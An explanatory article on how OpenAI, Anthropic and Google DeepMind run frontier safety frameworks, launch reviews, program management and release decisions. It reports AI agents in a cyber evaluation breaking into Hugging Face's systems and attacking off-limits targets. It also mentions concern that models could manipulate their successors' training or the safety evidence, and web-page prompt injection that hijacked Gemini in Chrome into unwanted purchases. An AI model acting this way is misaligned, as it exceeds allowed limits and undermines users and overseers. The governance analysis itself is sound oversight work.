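# Program management of frontier safety frameworks and model launch reviews

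## What are frontier safety frameworks and launch reviews?

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI company publishes for its most advanced models, called frontier models. The policy sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for, which protections each ability requires, and who must approve a release. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A launch review is the internal process that applies such a policy to one model or product. Staff collect the evidence, and senior people decide whether to release the model or product and on what conditions.

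The frameworks deal only with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what the company calls catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Smaller harms fall under other company rules. For this reason, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now deals with political manipulation mainly through its usage policies.

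### One threshold, from risk to release

The frameworks share the same basic steps. The company names a severe risk and sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become necessary. It then tests its models for that ability, requires safeguards, makes a decision and publishes an account of it. Safeguards are protections against misuse, theft or unwanted behaviour of a model. They include classifiers that block harmful requests, limits on who gets access, and security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds are a good example because the company's models reached both in 2026.

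OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Cyberattack qualifies for two reasons. A capable model could upset the balance between attack and defence by removing the bottlenecks that now limit attackers, chiefly the need for skilled labour. It could also break through OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, leaving the company without the means to track any other risk.

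The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is at High if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is at Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

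OpenAI runs a capability assessment, which combines tests with expert judgment, to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Every covered model first goes through automated tests. For each test, the company decides beforehand which score would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. If doubt remains, the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews evidence under the framework, can ask for a "deep dive" with human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The tests run on a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI tries to test a variant that almost never refuses and has the best available tools. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Training may continue after the checkpoint is saved, so someone has to judge whether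 the result still holds for the version that customers get.

Astra, the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, went through all this in the late summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, gave fuller evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, which makes the score weaker evidence than it looks. It therefore built a second set from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this set and used two zero-days in the process. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened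 browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks.

These are OpenAI's own results. The expert trials covered only one browser and one operating system, while the threshold concerns many critical systems. OpenAI's framework allows for this gap because it lets the company decide based on all the evidence, not scores alone. "Critical" was therefore a judgment, and another committee might have made it earlier or later.

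If OpenAI finds that a model has reached the High level, it requires security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Version 2 of the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

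OpenAI applied version 2's definition of Critical to Astra before it had published a successor to that version. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let other work continue. Whether that satisfied the instruction to halt depends on whether the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, and version 2 has no such standard to compare them with. An outside critic had made a related complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, arguing that version 2's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra case partly supports this complaint, because OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company also decides what is sufficient.

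OpenAI published results from its jailbreak tests, which are attempts to trick a model past its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Another test was based on a July incident in which OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of the simulated runs, and Astra did so in none. Because Astra did not refuse every jailbreak request, OpenAI added classifiers, stricter treatment of risky accounts and monitoring that can stop a task midway.

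Once it has both kinds of evidence, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its *Safety overview* (2026), which confirmed the Critical designation. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers kept access to the most powerful cyber functions.

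A launch can also involve an existing model. OpenAI applies the framework when it lets customers fine-tune an existing model, releases a model's weights, or adds a feature significant enough to make the earlier reports out of date. The framework also covers smaller models derived from larger ones if they are unexpectedly capable.

Anthropic follows the same steps but defines the links between them less strictly. Its current policy has four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, so the finding that held up Astra has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also no longer tries to specify in detail beforehand which tests and safeguards each threshold will need. It asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and concedes that developers may differ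 greatly on what makes a good argument.

### Stages and documents

A model can do harm before any customer sees it. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Anthropic is concerned that AI systems used heavily inside a developer might be able to manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research in sandboxes, internal deployment and external deployment, and says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. A single model may therefore need several reviews, the last of them before public launch.

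For each review, the decision-makers receive a set of documents called the launch file. At OpenAI, the core of this file is two reports. The Capabilities Report contains the test results. The Safeguards Report matches each way severe harm could occur with the protections against it, and includes evidence of how well those protections work and an estimate of the remaining risk.

A system card is a public document that describes the tests, risks and safeguards for a single model release, and it usually appears at release. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has on the market at a given date and some that it uses only internally. In this report, the company must also say whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. If a model marks a large step up, Anthropic must provide a separate analysis when it releases the model, or within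 30 days of finding that it has such a model in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

OpenAI wrote in November that it had also introduced safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has much the same form. Its section on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, some of which rest on sub-claims. The claim that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed rests on four sub-claims, two of which use only the weaker phrase "somewhat unlikely". Readers who doubt the conclusion can see which step to challenge.

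### Versions of the frameworks

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed, dated 18 December. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, and in the same month all three companies and others signed commitments at an AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for severe risks. Anthropic's version 2.0 took effect in October 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as having a sharper focus and clearer operational guidance. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite that introduced Risk Reports and turned some earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework also dates from 2026.

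The frameworks now in use are Anthropic's version 3.4 (effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it "will evolve" its framework to cover training as well as deployment, but gave no date. Press coverage described the change in stronger terms, as in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

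In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", so its staff now work from two partly overlapping documents.

Small revisions can matter as much as large ones to the people doing the work, because they may have to begin an assessment under one version and finish it under the next. Anthropic (2026) lists three updates between April and the end of May 2026, and a fourth followed in July. One of them changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and another defined the threshold for automated AI research more clearly.

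### Why the policy needs coordinators

When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it warned that safeguards for stronger models would take "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". Measuring what a model can do had been a job mostly for specialists in testing. Protecting a release draws in nearly everyone else. The framework names the reports but not the teams that write them, so an outsider has to infer the division of labour from the work itself. For a launch like Astra's it would look roughly like this:

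| Team | What it has to deliver |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | Test results on the chosen checkpoint, expert trials, the Capabilities Report |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, misuse classifiers, results of attacks on both, the Safeguards Report |
| Security | Isolated environments for training and testing, protection of the weights |
| Legal | A check of the public documents against the law, and a view on what the company may redact |
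| Policy | Arrangements with the government agencies and safety organisations that test the model |
| Product | Access tiers, and a design for what users see when a monitor stops their task |
| Communications | The announcement, its timing, and claims that match the system card |

The teams depend on each other's work. Product staff cannot decide who gets which functions until the company knows which threshold the model has reached, and the communications team cannot publish a refusal rate until the safeguards team has measured it, so a late finding disrupts every team's schedule. OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. By the next day it had committed to stricter isolation, monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, and tests by government agencies, while its evaluators were still working on the final conclusion.

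Some duties are shared by several teams. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so this safety requirement takes up computing power that researchers would like to use for other work.

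None of the seven teams owns the whole process. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges the evidence, but other people produce it. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy and giving it enough resources, but someone still has to do the daily work of making sure the pieces arrive in order. Companies hire program managers for this work. They coordinate work across teams without managing those teams.

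In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It also extended the interval between evaluations to six months and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking whether it was following its policy.

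## What does a program manager for a safety framework do?

Anthropic was already hiring for this kind of tracking before it reviewed its first year under the policy. Its job advertisement, *Technical Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, probably dates from February 2024. The role was to plan the work, report progress and problems to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and prepare material for a quarterly report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board. One sample project was to collect staff forecasts of AI progress so that executives and directors could estimate how soon stricter requirements would apply.

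Advertisements like this give more detail about the daily work than the frameworks do, but they are written to recruit, and the actual job may differ from the description. Five of them cover most of the work at the three companies. Anthropic advertised for a *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* in January 2026 and again, with rewritten text, in July. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* was on the company's website in June 2026, and its *Research Program Manager, Governance* in September. Google DeepMind's *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety Launch* dates from September 2025. The July text and Google DeepMind's are copies from job boards, while the others come from the employers' own sites.

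| Advertisement | What the person tracks | Documents | Meetings | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Goals for reducing risk, and whether the company's activities fit the policy | Plans and risk assessments | Regular check-ins with teams | Not stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every model and the obligations it triggers, and all commitments under the policy | Risk Reports, Capability Reports, decision memos, approval packets | Launch readiness forums, system card reviews | Not stated |
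| OpenAI, safety | Risks, mitigations and decision points for each release | Risk tables, monitoring plans | None named | Not stated (Safety Systems team) |
| OpenAI, governance | Decisions, their conditions, exceptions and open questions | Assessments, recommendations, decision materials | Reviews by governance bodies | Not stated (Research Program Management) |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluations, requirements, risks and dependencies for each launch | Launch plans | None named | Not stated (Post-Training & Alignment program managers) |

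The last column is empty because none of the companies states whether its program manager's boss answers for the release date or for the policy. This matters because the program manager's incentives depend on it. Google DeepMind does describe its program manager as a member of the "go-to-market team", the group that brings products to customers, so the person who has to make sure that a launch is safe is on a team that wants to launch.

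Some program managers run the safety work for one launch at a time, some run the policy across all of a company's models, and some support a committee that makes decisions.

### Running one launch

Google DeepMind's program manager leads the "safe and compliant deployment" of products built on generative AI. Much of the job is changing the launch plan when a test runs late or a new requirement appears, so that the product still passes every required check. The program manager has to rely on persuasion when working with product teams, engineers and Google's Trust & Safety group, which deals with abuse of Google's products.

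Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* describes a narrower and more technical job. For every new model, someone has to configure, test and scale up the misuse classifiers on several platforms with different hardware and deadlines. Classifiers use computing power, slow down the model's answers and, if they are too strict, block legitimate customers. Anthropic wants the program manager to balance these drawbacks against robustness "in real time" during a launch. This involves more than scheduling, because a setting that reduces false alarms may also let more harmful requests through. Anthropic does not specify which of these choices the program manager may make alone.

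OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards*, listed on the company's site in November 2026, does similar work for ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer API. OpenAI also wants this person to represent customers and developers when leaders make decisions. The same employee may therefore have to argue both for full safety coverage before a sensitive release and for a model that refuses less.

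OpenAI's safety program manager has a wider job, which includes following each release from early scoping to the review after launch and running standing programs such as incident management and regular updates to safeguards. OpenAI asks for strong knowledge of content moderation, which suggests that its safety reviews cover everyday harms as well as the severe ones in the Preparedness Framework.

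A large launch needs several coordinators. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Launches* (2026) advertises for someone to run the whole release, and safety appears in none of the nine duties listed. That person keeps the teams' work moving, weighs speed against quality and scope, and logs decisions. In another advertisement, Anthropic seeks a program manager for evaluations to track which tests are ready for a launch and which results are good enough for marketing. A third program manager, for security, runs the projects Anthropic needs to meet its security commitments under the policy. A safety requirement can therefore pass through several program managers before it reaches the person responsible for the launch date.

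Google DeepMind also involves some of its safety program managers in training models. *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, which had a deadline of March 2026, lists as the first duty delivering the data used to train Gemini models to behave safely. The program manager also has to understand the safety tests well enough to judge whether they measure the right problem, and leads a team of other program managers. By June, Google DeepMind's *Technical Program Manager, Safety, Alignment and Collaboration* (2026) again described a broader post, whose holder manages projects across several teams in the last phase of Gemini's training and is the "trusted owner of project status". It no longer lists launches as a duty, though other staff may have taken them over.

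### Running the policy across all models

A launch manager at Anthropic hands the work over once a release is stable and moves on to the next one, but the policy manager's work is continuous. In the July advertisement, Anthropic describes a cycle of evaluations, reports, safeguard checks, board approvals and public commitments that someone has to keep on schedule while the company releases models faster and faster.

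The program manager's first duty is to keep a single record of every model and the obligations it triggers, such as a new evaluation or a section in the next Risk Report. This lets anyone in the company see the status of all the work, not just their own team's part. The program manager also keeps the commitments tracker, which covers the company's safety goals, the dates of its evaluations and the updates it owes the public.

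The program manager also manages Risk Reports and Capability Reports from the first test results through review to publication. Before each launch, they collect the safeguards and security teams' reviews and check that the model meets the standard that applies to it. Anthropic still calls these checks "ASL safeguard readiness checks". It built the earlier versions of its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of protections. Anthropic has since moved to written arguments for safety, but it still applies the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, so its staff work with parts of both systems.

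When Anthropic changes the policy, the program manager takes the new version through internal review, board approval and publication. They also represent the policy in launch readiness forums, the meetings where teams determine whether a release can go ahead. There, they make sure the people responsible for the policy take part when a decision is needed.

One of these duties, the work on Risk Reports, overlaps with another job. In May 2026 Anthropic advertised *Research Operations, External Artifacts*, a post running the production of system cards. This person collects drafts from dozens of researchers, edits them and checks for contradictory claims. By August Anthropic had a version of the same post built around Risk Reports, with responsibility for producing them "end to end". In July it had used almost the same words for the policy manager's part in these reports. Perhaps one person handles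 the writing and the other the approvals, or perhaps the duty moved. If both people are responsible for the reports, they need a clear division of work, and Anthropic has not publicly described one.

Only Anthropic has advertised a program management job named after its framework. Google DeepMind does not mention its Frontier Safety Framework in the 2025 launch advertisement or in any of three program management advertisements from 2026. It does mention the framework in an engineering advertisement, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations*, which is for someone to build defences against severe risks. The company describes this work as feeding directly into its commitments under the framework. Someone at Google DeepMind presumably keeps track of those commitments, but the company does not indicate who in these advertisements.

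### Supporting a committee

The work of OpenAI's governance program manager centers on decisions. One hire may focus on safety advice and board oversight, deployment governance, or standards and commitments to partners, and need not cover all three. OpenAI does not name the committees involved, but the first area probably includes the Safety Advisory Group.

Before a committee meets, the program manager gathers technical and policy evidence and turns it into an assessment or a recommendation. OpenAI wants someone who tests assumptions, looks for conflicting evidence and works out with experts what the results support. The program manager also helps the committee's chair decide which questions to put to the members. This influences the substance of a review, since a committee is unlikely to settle a question that isn't on its agenda.

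After the meeting, the program manager records the decision and the reasons for it, along with any conditions, exceptions and unresolved questions. Each condition needs an owner, a deadline and a way to check that the work is complete. For example, if a committee approves a release on the condition that a new monitor is running first, and nobody follows up, the release could go ahead without the monitor.

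Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is the *Senior Program Manager, Safety, Alignment, and Collaboration* (2026), which supports the vice president of Safety and Alignment. The duties include preparing executive reviews, but most concern budgets, staff numbers and yearly goals, so the role is closer to a chief of staff than to a committee secretary.

### From generalist to compliance manager

In the first version of its advertisement for a policy manager, posted on 16 January 2026, Anthropic sought a "pragmatic generalist" to help the security, alignment and safeguards teams set ambitious but achievable goals and gather information about the risks from its models. The manager would also advise colleagues on regulation and identify protections worth developing further or sharing with other AI companies. The job had few fixed outputs, and Anthropic wanted someone willing to let the work develop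 in unexpected directions.

Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed the second version of the job posting in early July. Anthropic now wanted someone to "own the operations" behind the policy. The role no longer included advising on regulation or searching for promising protections. The team had proposed changes to the policy in January, but the program manager's duty in July was to get each new version approved and published. Anthropic also asked for a background in compliance programs, and for approval packets that needed little rework before they reached senior leaders. The top of the salary range was $50,000 lower.

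Anthropic rewrote the policy between the two advertisements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that earlier versions set out the protections required at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Those versions already required some regular work, such as evaluations at fixed intervals, and version 3.0 added more. Besides the Risk Reports, Anthropic now has to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which it grades its own progress.

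These duties recur whether or not a model has reached a new threshold, and they change often. In early April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its Roadmap goals and replaced one of them with more detailed ones. In late April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports and promised the Trust regular briefings. Each such change gives the policy manager another date to track or group to inform.

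The January text also fits this history. In it, Anthropic said it had to maintain plans for reducing risk and ongoing assessments of how much risk its models posed. Five and a half weeks later, version 3.0 made such plans and assessments formal requirements, called the Roadmap and the Risk Report. The simplest reading is that Anthropic was still designing the system in January and by July needed someone to run it.

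This reading is uncertain. A job board still showed Anthropic's January text as live at the end of March, so the company apparently did not rewrite the advertisement as soon as it rewrote the policy. The two kinds of work also predate 2026. In 2024 Anthropic advertised for a *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team*, who would help put the policy into practice and make decisions where necessary. The same year it advertised for a *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team*, who would look for weaknesses in the plans and work closely with the technical program manager for the policy. The July job is more like that technical program manager's job than the generalist's. Anthropic may have filled the generalist post in the spring and then looked for a different kind of person.

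A job advertisement cannot prove that the company hired anyone, that the tracker is accurate, or that a launch has ever waited for a missing review. Both advertisements are better evidence of what the companies lacked when they wrote them than of what they have now. Anthropic wanted the new program manager to "build" the infrastructure and to make the tracker the system of record, which suggests that it was not yet the system of record in July. OpenAI wrote that its safety team was "in need of" someone to streamline its reviews.

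### One launch from scoping to review

In this example, one program manager has all the duties in these advertisements and a new model to launch. In practice, several people would share the work. The companies list the duties but seldom give their order, so part of the sequence is inference.

The work begins while the release is still a proposal. The program manager opens a risk table, which OpenAI mentions but doesn't define. It presumably lists the ways the model could cause harm and the planned protection against each. The program manager also finds out which reviews the release needs, as OpenAI asks of its governance staff, and adds the model to the company's record of obligations. If nobody is sure whether a law applies, the lawyers have to answer, but the program manager asks them early and makes sure the other teams hear the answer.

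The program manager then plans how the reviews fit into the research and product schedules and writes a checklist for the release. At Anthropic, this checklist covers the settings of each classifier, the levels at which monitoring raises an alarm, the steps for undoing a change that goes wrong, and the points where one team has to wait for another. The program manager also works with the engineers who run the models to determine how much computing power the classifiers will need, because a protection that is too slow or too expensive at full scale may have to change before launch.

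While the evaluators test the model, the program manager tracks which results have arrived and which tests still lack scores from older models for comparison. The evaluators are responsible for the results, but the program manager has to read their report and ask good questions, such as whether the tests ran on the version of the model that customers will get. The program manager then summarizes the report in a short memo for the people who will decide. If two experts disagree about what a result means, the memo should include the disagreement, since OpenAI asks for summaries that preserve limits and uncertainty.

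Engineers build the safeguards during the same weeks. The program manager can notice that a classifier's test results are missing or fall short of the standard, but cannot repair a weak classifier. Anthropic wants its policy manager to find such gaps "early enough to act on them". Fixing a gap found a month before launch may take only a few more engineers, but if it is found the day before, the company has to choose between a delay and an exception.

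The program manager then assembles the approval packet and attends the review of the system card, whose draft a colleague from research operations has been checking against the company's other safety documents. At the launch readiness forum, the program manager reports which requirements the model meets and which remain open. Executives decide whether to release the model. The program manager records the decision and assigns someone to be responsible for each condition.

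On launch day, the division of labour is less clear. Anthropic's safeguards program manager leads the "war room" for safeguards, where staff from several teams watch the release together, and may have to be there early in the morning or late at night. The duties include "driving go/no-go calls", which could mean getting the right executive to decide quickly or making the decision personally. If a classifier fails when customers are already using the model, there may be little time to settle who decides.

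Over the following days, the program manager tracks how often the classifiers flag each group of customers. If a classifier blocks too much legitimate work, they discuss with researchers whether to retrain it first, and they manage exemptions for business customers. Once the flag rates settle, a permanent engineering team takes over the monitoring. At OpenAI, the process ends with a post-launch review, and the program manager has to make sure its lessons lead to changes in the safeguards, tools and review process before the next model arrives.

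## Who decides whether a model is trained further or released?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, a committee decides. At Anthropic, management appears to decide in ordinary cases, while the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reasoning in some harder cases. Decisions about training are less settled. OpenAI wrote its approval rules mainly for releases and did not propose separate rules for large training runs until September 2026.

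### OpenAI: who advises, decides and can reverse

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to "leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

The group has more power over the earlier steps. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and whether the model has crossed a threshold. A release can depend on the threshold decision, because a model below the High level needs none of the safeguards required at that level.

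Leadership may also decide without the group. OpenAI added this rule to the framework "for the avoidance of doubt" and explained that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot block a release by never finishing its review. A company has an obvious reason to want this rule, since endless delay would amount to a veto. But the rule also lets the chief executive release a model before the group has reached a view, even when there is no emergency. Emergencies have a separate fast track, in which the group handles a report urgently while its chair works out an immediate response with leadership.

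Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms that it can renew, and picks the chair, who settles questions for the group when needed. OpenAI intends the short terms to keep perspectives fresh, but they also mean that a member who wants to stay needs the approval of the person whose plans the group reviews. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so members have to consider the launch as well as the danger.

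The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can review them and demand reports from leadership, but the framework does not give it a vote on each release. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. After a release, OpenAI can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of published weights, so directors need to hear about a disputed release before it happens.

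Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. At least some staff can therefore learn if the chief executive overrules the group, and they can report a suspected violation of the framework.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 added another board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the European Union. Its directors oversee what EU law calls systemic risk. OpenAI does not explain whether they could hold back a European launch that the chief executive had approved. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment decisions.

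The two documents also set different harm thresholds. The newer one covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the older document. Leadership may therefore have to accept a risk under the newer document that does not count as severe under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it records, for each model it deploys, why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A program manager can monitor those conditions after the launch.

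### Anthropic: management, board and Trust

Until February 2026, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold and whether to deploy it. They had to share their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead.

Version 3.0 shifted the focus from individual models to the Risk Report. According to GovAI, the Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees compliance. The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. GovAI also suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. This implies that version 3.0 had no such rule and left ordinary releases to management.

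Arguments from marginal risk deserve the extra approval that Anthropic requires because, if every developer measures itself against the others, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing. OpenAI allows a similar argument but sets conditions for it instead of requiring a special board vote. It may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without equivalent protection. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor.

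Approving a Risk Report is also different from approving a release, because the report may cover models that customers are already using. If the board rejected such a report, it would be objecting to a release that management had already carried out, unless Anthropic had brought it the analysis before the launch.

The Trust is the part of this structure least directly involved in the launch. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of the company's management and investors, and they hold no equity, so they don't personally lose money if a product is delayed. In July the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The drawback of this independence is that the trustees rely on the company for most of their information.

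Under Version 3.2, from April, the Trust approves the outside reviewers of Risk Reports and may now "request" an outside review itself, according to Anthropic's changelog. Version 3.0 had guaranteed an outside review only if Anthropic had significantly redacted the report and the model was "highly capable", which is a very high bar. The changelog does not specify whether Anthropic may refuse a request.

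Nothing in this structure automatically requires anyone to stop a model. Version 3.0 dropped the earlier commitment to pause, and version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Stopping a model now requires someone to make that decision and defend it, possibly against colleagues who want to proceed.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt stricter controls for the most dangerous systems. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need controls that stop any insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. Anthropic treats this as a recommendation that it cannot promise to follow alone. By making it, Anthropic still admits that a CEO's approval may not be enough protection when the CEO is one of the people the controls have to restrain.

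### Google DeepMind: models and applications

At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). On paper, that gives it more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. But Google describes the forum in half a sentence, without naming its members or explaining how they settle disagreements. Outsiders cannot tell how many members are also responsible for product deadlines, or whether a more senior executive can overrule them.

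Applications built on the models go through separate reviews. Google runs some of these reviews through what it calls "launch infrastructure", presumably software that routes each launch to the right checks. Central teams of experts review the risks, and various forums handle particular kinds of application.

Google's Chrome browser shows why one approval would not be enough. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, hidden instructions on a web page could hijack the model and, for example, cause it to make a purchase the user didn't want. Google added a second model that vetoes actions that don't fit the user's intent, limited which sites' data the agent can touch, and required the user to confirm payments and social media posts. These protections are outside Gemini itself, so a committee that reviewed only the model could not have judged them.

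The approval of a model therefore does not carry over to the products built on it. If a product team gives an agent a new permission late in the schedule, someone has to notice that an application review may need reopening, even though the model has not changed.

Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and board members from its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The council advises on long-term risks and opportunities. Google does not describe it as having a role in individual launches, so its board members are not a check on any particular release.

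Outsiders contribute evidence to these decisions. The decision to release Gemini 3 was Google's, but the company first gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. It also published its reasons for considering the model safe to deploy.

### Approval before a training run

Customers cannot use a model until someone opens access, so a release has a natural decision point. Training proceeds in stages over weeks or months without such a point, and each stage can produce a more capable model inside the company.

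Version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets requirements during development at the Critical level. It also lets OpenAI assess a checkpoint during development if the company's forecasts point to a severe risk. Otherwise, the framework does not require formal approval before a training run begins.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning runs, in which a model tries out actions and learns from rewards for good results. Staff would have to prepare a safety case before a frontier run. Several senior people would review it, and any one of them could veto the run. The executives responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case, including in their performance reviews.

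The veto would let a single reviewer block a run, whereas in the Safety Advisory Group the chair can settle a disagreement and leadership can then ignore the result. Suppose that three reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a safety case. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But the veto would also block more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly rejects one sound run in ten, the company would block about 27% of them, since 1 − 0.9³ is 0.271. These numbers are only an illustration, and the real gain would probably be smaller, because reviewers who read the same document and rely on the same test results will tend to miss the same flaws.

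The rule on performance reviews addresses a different weakness: an executive who gets a run approved normally benefits, while the harm from a bad safety case may fall on other people. Holding the executive responsible for the case means they share some of the consequences. Whether this improves safety cases depends on what the company rewards. If admitting a serious doubt counts against executives, the rule could lead them to express more confidence in a safety case than they have.

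These were proposed guidelines. OpenAI's November account of its safety cases and stage-by-stage reviews confirms part of the proposal, but not that individual reviewers hold a veto or that anyone's performance review has included a safety case. The version of the Preparedness Framework still in use gives the final decision to leadership. Unless OpenAI changes that text or binds its chief executive in some other way, leadership might still be able to overrule a reviewer's veto.

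Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally announced a decision to delay training the company's next model. Pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model, would begin in January 2027 instead of November 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to any incident. Anthropic first wants to better protect its models' weights and improve its alignment standards, and it may wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. In the announcement, Amodei did not say who else had to agree or what would count as satisfactory.

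### The three lines of defence

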